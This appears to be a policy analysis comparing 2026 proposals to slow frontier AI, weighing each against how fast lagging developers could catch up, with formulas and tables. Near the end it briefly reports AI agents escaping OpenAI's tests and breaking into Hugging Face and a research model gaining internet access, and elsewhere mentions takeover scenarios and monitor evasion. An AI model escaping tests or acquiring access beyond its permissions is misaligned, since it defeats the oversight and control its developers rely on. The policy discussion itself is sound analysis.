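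### What made restraint possible

A research community spread over many laboratories can restrain itself, although some people argue that it cannot. It did so in the pause of 1974, and the norm against creating gene-edited babies has held for more than a decade, with one known breach. In a few cases, norms and funders have held back a field for years. There is little evidence for the claim that journals can do the same, since they delayed the two flu papers by only months.

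In every case, though, the restriction covered a small part of a field. A biologist who stopped working on tumour-virus genes in 1974 could use the same skills and equipment on something else, and lost no customers. A company that stops developing better AI models gives up its main product while its rivals keep selling theirs. The insulin race is the closest match, and it is also where researchers did the most to get around the rules. But insulin was one drug, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry.

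Matthew Cobb argues that people need to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and cites AI as a case where it is already too late to do much. He may be too pessimistic about narrow limits. Moonshot reduced its own model's hacking ability before releasing the weights, even though it had competitors and customers to think about. An agreement among many developers not to build a few specific capabilities would resemble the biologists' pauses much more than a general slowdown would.

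AI also lacks a funder like the NIH, which paid for most of the work and could punish a breach by withholding grants. Private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for frontier models. Suppliers of advanced chips perhaps have the most similar power, since developers everywhere depend on a few of them, but they make more money when AI development speeds up.

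## Current proposals to slow the frontier and their estimated effect

Since September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and several research groups have published plans for slowing frontier AI. Some would limit how much compute labs use for research or how well their models may predict text. Others would make labs wait before using a new model, or put the world's chips under inspection.

All of them depend on follower speed, because a delay lasts only until somebody else gets there. Suppose the frontier labs would have reached a capability in T months, followers are L months behind, and a plan aims for a delay of D months. The plan works only if followers need at least T + D months, so their speed s has to satisfy

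s ≤ (T + L) / (T + D).

The table shows the highest follower speed that a plan could tolerate for a capability that was 12 months away.

| Delay sought | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 years | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 years | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A plan that slows only the leaders can delay progress by less than the followers' lag even if followers move at the frontier's old pace. The rough estimates given earlier put follower speed at one third to two thirds of that pace. If they are right, such a plan could delay progress by a year and perhaps two, but not five.

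### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei proposes three steps in his September essay. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access that employees have, so they can check how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei expects the companies to need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

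The second step does not cover Chinese companies, and Amodei would slow them by restricting their access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay was a call for Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If followers lag by six months, a one-year delay requires a follower speed of at most 0.75, and a two-year delay requires at most 0.5. These limits assume the table's 12-month horizon, which may be too long, because Amodei fears that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. For a capability six months away, the limit for a two-year delay drops to 0.4.

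*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better successors with little human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. But Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. To restrain China, he supports three export-control bills, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

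The proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can deploy new capabilities, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Followers usually lag the leading labs by longer than that, so they could hardly use the wait to catch up. But its effect on the frontier depends on whether "deploy" includes use inside the company. If it doesn't, labs could use each new model to build the next one while customers waited.

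The AI Futures Project suggested a stricter internal rule in August, under which labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If followers were exempt, they might be doing research with better models than the leaders were allowed to use, because their best models trail the leaders' by four to eight months on most measures.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Lifland estimated the effect of such a delay at two or three days. Anthropic says it is using the time partly to protect its model weights and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. This security work could matter more than the delay, since a thief who copied the weights would eliminate the company's lead at once.

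### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist makes a different proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends measuring progress by log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. If a text has N tokens and the model gave token i the probability pᵢ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it gave the correct token an average probability of about 40% (geometric mean). A loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

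Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss on OpenAI's test has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

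Companies are hard to compare by loss per token because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a whole text equally well but one splits it into 1.5 times as many tokens, its loss per token is a third lower. Evaluators could solve this by measuring the loss per character on a shared text.

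Kaplan raises three more serious problems. The limit ignores reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' capabilities after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

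Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating. A model that never uses the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice cheating this crude.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about methods that labs discover but are not allowed to use. These could leak to other developers, or let a lab that broke the agreement catch up very quickly. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic expects labs to spend the waiting time on better training methods. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still consider the limit better than nothing, and would add limits on algorithmic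 progress.

This plan works only if followers are slow. Labs would run at full speed until they reached the limit, so T is zero and followers reach it L/s months later. With a six-month lag, follower speed can be at most 0.5 if the monitoring milestone takes a year, or 0.25 if it takes two. Leaked methods would make followers faster during that time.

### Moving compute from research to customers

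*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a lab may use to make AI more capable. Each lab would log what its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. The paper illustrates this with an invented lab.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
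| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the compute that serves customers also counts towards the cap, because labs train on the resulting conversations. This brings the capped share to about 66% before and 20% after.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more lasting agreement in place.

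By a rough calculation, the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year if the lab was otherwise 7 to 11 months away from it. Cutting the research share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold, but research slows by less than that. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, the capped lab works at about 47% of its normal speed. The AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work, uses a steeper relation for the intelligence explosion itself, in which ten times the compute makes it five times as fast. With that relation, the lab works at about 36% of its normal speed. The one-year estimate therefore fits a forecast that the intelligence explosion would otherwise have come in the second half of 2027. If it was further off, the same cap would delay it by longer.

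The delay also shrinks if a company outside the cap reaches the same capabilities first. If that company starts six months behind, the cap gains the full year only if the company's speed is at most about 0.7. At a speed of 1, the cap would gain only six months. Most Chinese companies probably stay below 0.7 because they lack chips, but a large American company that trails for other reasons might not. Meta and Amazon have plenty of compute, and could use it at full speed if the cap applied only to the current leaders. The longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), has an appendix on limiting the scheme to frontier companies. To cover companies like Meta and Amazon, the scheme should select companies by how many chips they have as well as how good their models are.

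One advantage of the cap over shrinking the labs is that the labs would keep buying and using chips, leaving fewer for followers. But selling more than twice as much access to their models would give followers more answers to train on.

Labs might also cheat. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to get around it, for instance by running research on outside computers or labelling it as safety work. They think extra measures could reduce the error to around 6%. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

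### Treaties that cover the followers too

Some plans would include followers in the agreement. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

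The limits on research are meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the limits on chips. A cluster of 16 H100s needs almost five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, the same cluster could train an equally good model in about 50 days. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, since many important innovations need only a few chips.

An agreement like this would have to last for many years. According to the table, a ten-year delay requires anyone outside the agreement to progress at no more than about a seventh of the frontier's current pace. That is realistic only if nearly all advanced chips are in countries that have signed.

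Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes Plan A, another deal between the United States and China. It would pause AI software progress from about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion would begin, while letting the number of chips grow. The deal would also reportedly make new algorithms public, which would remove the reason to steal them but give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips. Plan A therefore hardly depends on how fast followers can make their own discoveries, but it requires developers outside the inspections to have almost no compute.

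The growing stock of chips is dangerous if the deal breaks down. Forethought expects total compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's relation between compute and speed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

### The case that China would catch up

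Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. According to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. But after Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

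Figures in Chinese industry and science have taken a similar position. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei said Chinese labs could not yet see the risks American labs were reporting and should build faster. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, several senior advisers rejected a slowdown, in remarks first reported by the South China Morning Post. *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, as saying, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than a few company chiefs.

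This gives opponents of pacing a strong argument. The leaders would give up a lead of four to eight months to competitors who have said publicly that they will not slow down. Those competitors already have the leaders' papers and can query their models. AI now speeds up AI research, so a company that got ahead during a slowdown could use its better models to stay ahead after it ended. The most capable model in the world would then belong to a company without embedded evaluators, which might publish the weights. Tighter chip controls are the obvious remedy, but they also strengthen Chinese suspicion that pacing is a way to hold China back, which makes Amodei's third step less likely to succeed.

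I find no good answer in the plans to the last point, but the rest of the case assumes that followers can match most of the frontier's pace on their own. If they move at half the frontier's pace, the leaders can slow down a good deal before anyone overtakes them. The advisers' views also leave some room for a narrower agreement. Faisal reports that Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which overlaps with Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement. Gong wants AI companies to face strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation.

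### Spending the lead in compute

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States could slow down and keep its advantage over China, because that advantage lies in chips rather than in its few months' lead in research. With nine times China's compute, it could match China's research with a small share of its chips and use the rest to run AI across its economy and armed forces. If China's total compute is 1 unit and each country uses 0.5 units for research, China has 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

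The argument is weaker for a single lab, because the 15% cap would cut a leading American lab's research compute by a larger factor than its 3.5-fold lead over a Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese lab spent the usual 66% of its compute on research, it would have about a quarter more research compute than the American one. By Parrack's relation, the Chinese lab would then work at 53% of the American lab's pace before the cap, and the capped lab at 47%. At those rates, the Chinese lab would need more than eight years to close a six-month gap, not counting what it could gain by copying.

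But if the Chinese lab doubled its compute, it would work at 75% of the old American pace and catch up in under two years. This could happen if export controls failed or Chinese companies pooled their chips, and Parrack considers both objections. China's total compute at the end of 2025 was about three times xAI's. Chinese companies would have to neglect their customers to put most of it into one project, but their government might make them do so if it believed it could overtake the United States. A 15% cap is therefore viable only while the export controls work, and a government that adopted one should be ready to relax it.

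Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States at all, because rushing leads to accidents that cause major delays. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Sam Altman wrote that the company had slowed down "at a real competitive cost".

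The pauses show that a leading lab can stop its most important work at short notice and later resume it, even while its rivals carry on. They also give some support to Parrack's point about accidents, since safety problems forced OpenAI to stop.

The pauses can't show how fast followers would move without the leaders, because only one lab stopped and followers could still learn from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's existing models. The second pause also lasted only 11 days, so any effect on followers would be too small to detect.

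### Limits on release and limits on training

In June 2026, the American government limited who could use models, but not what labs could train. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order also called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

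Limits on training and limits on release could work well together, because the first slow the leaders and the second mainly slow followers, who can't query a model that hasn't been released. If longer waits before release added six months to a six-month lag, a two-year delay would hold with a follower speed of up to 0.67 instead of 0.5. The June measures were far too short to add six months.

Limiting the release of models does little by itself to delay the most capable one. It also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents that broke in had escaped from OpenAI's own tests.
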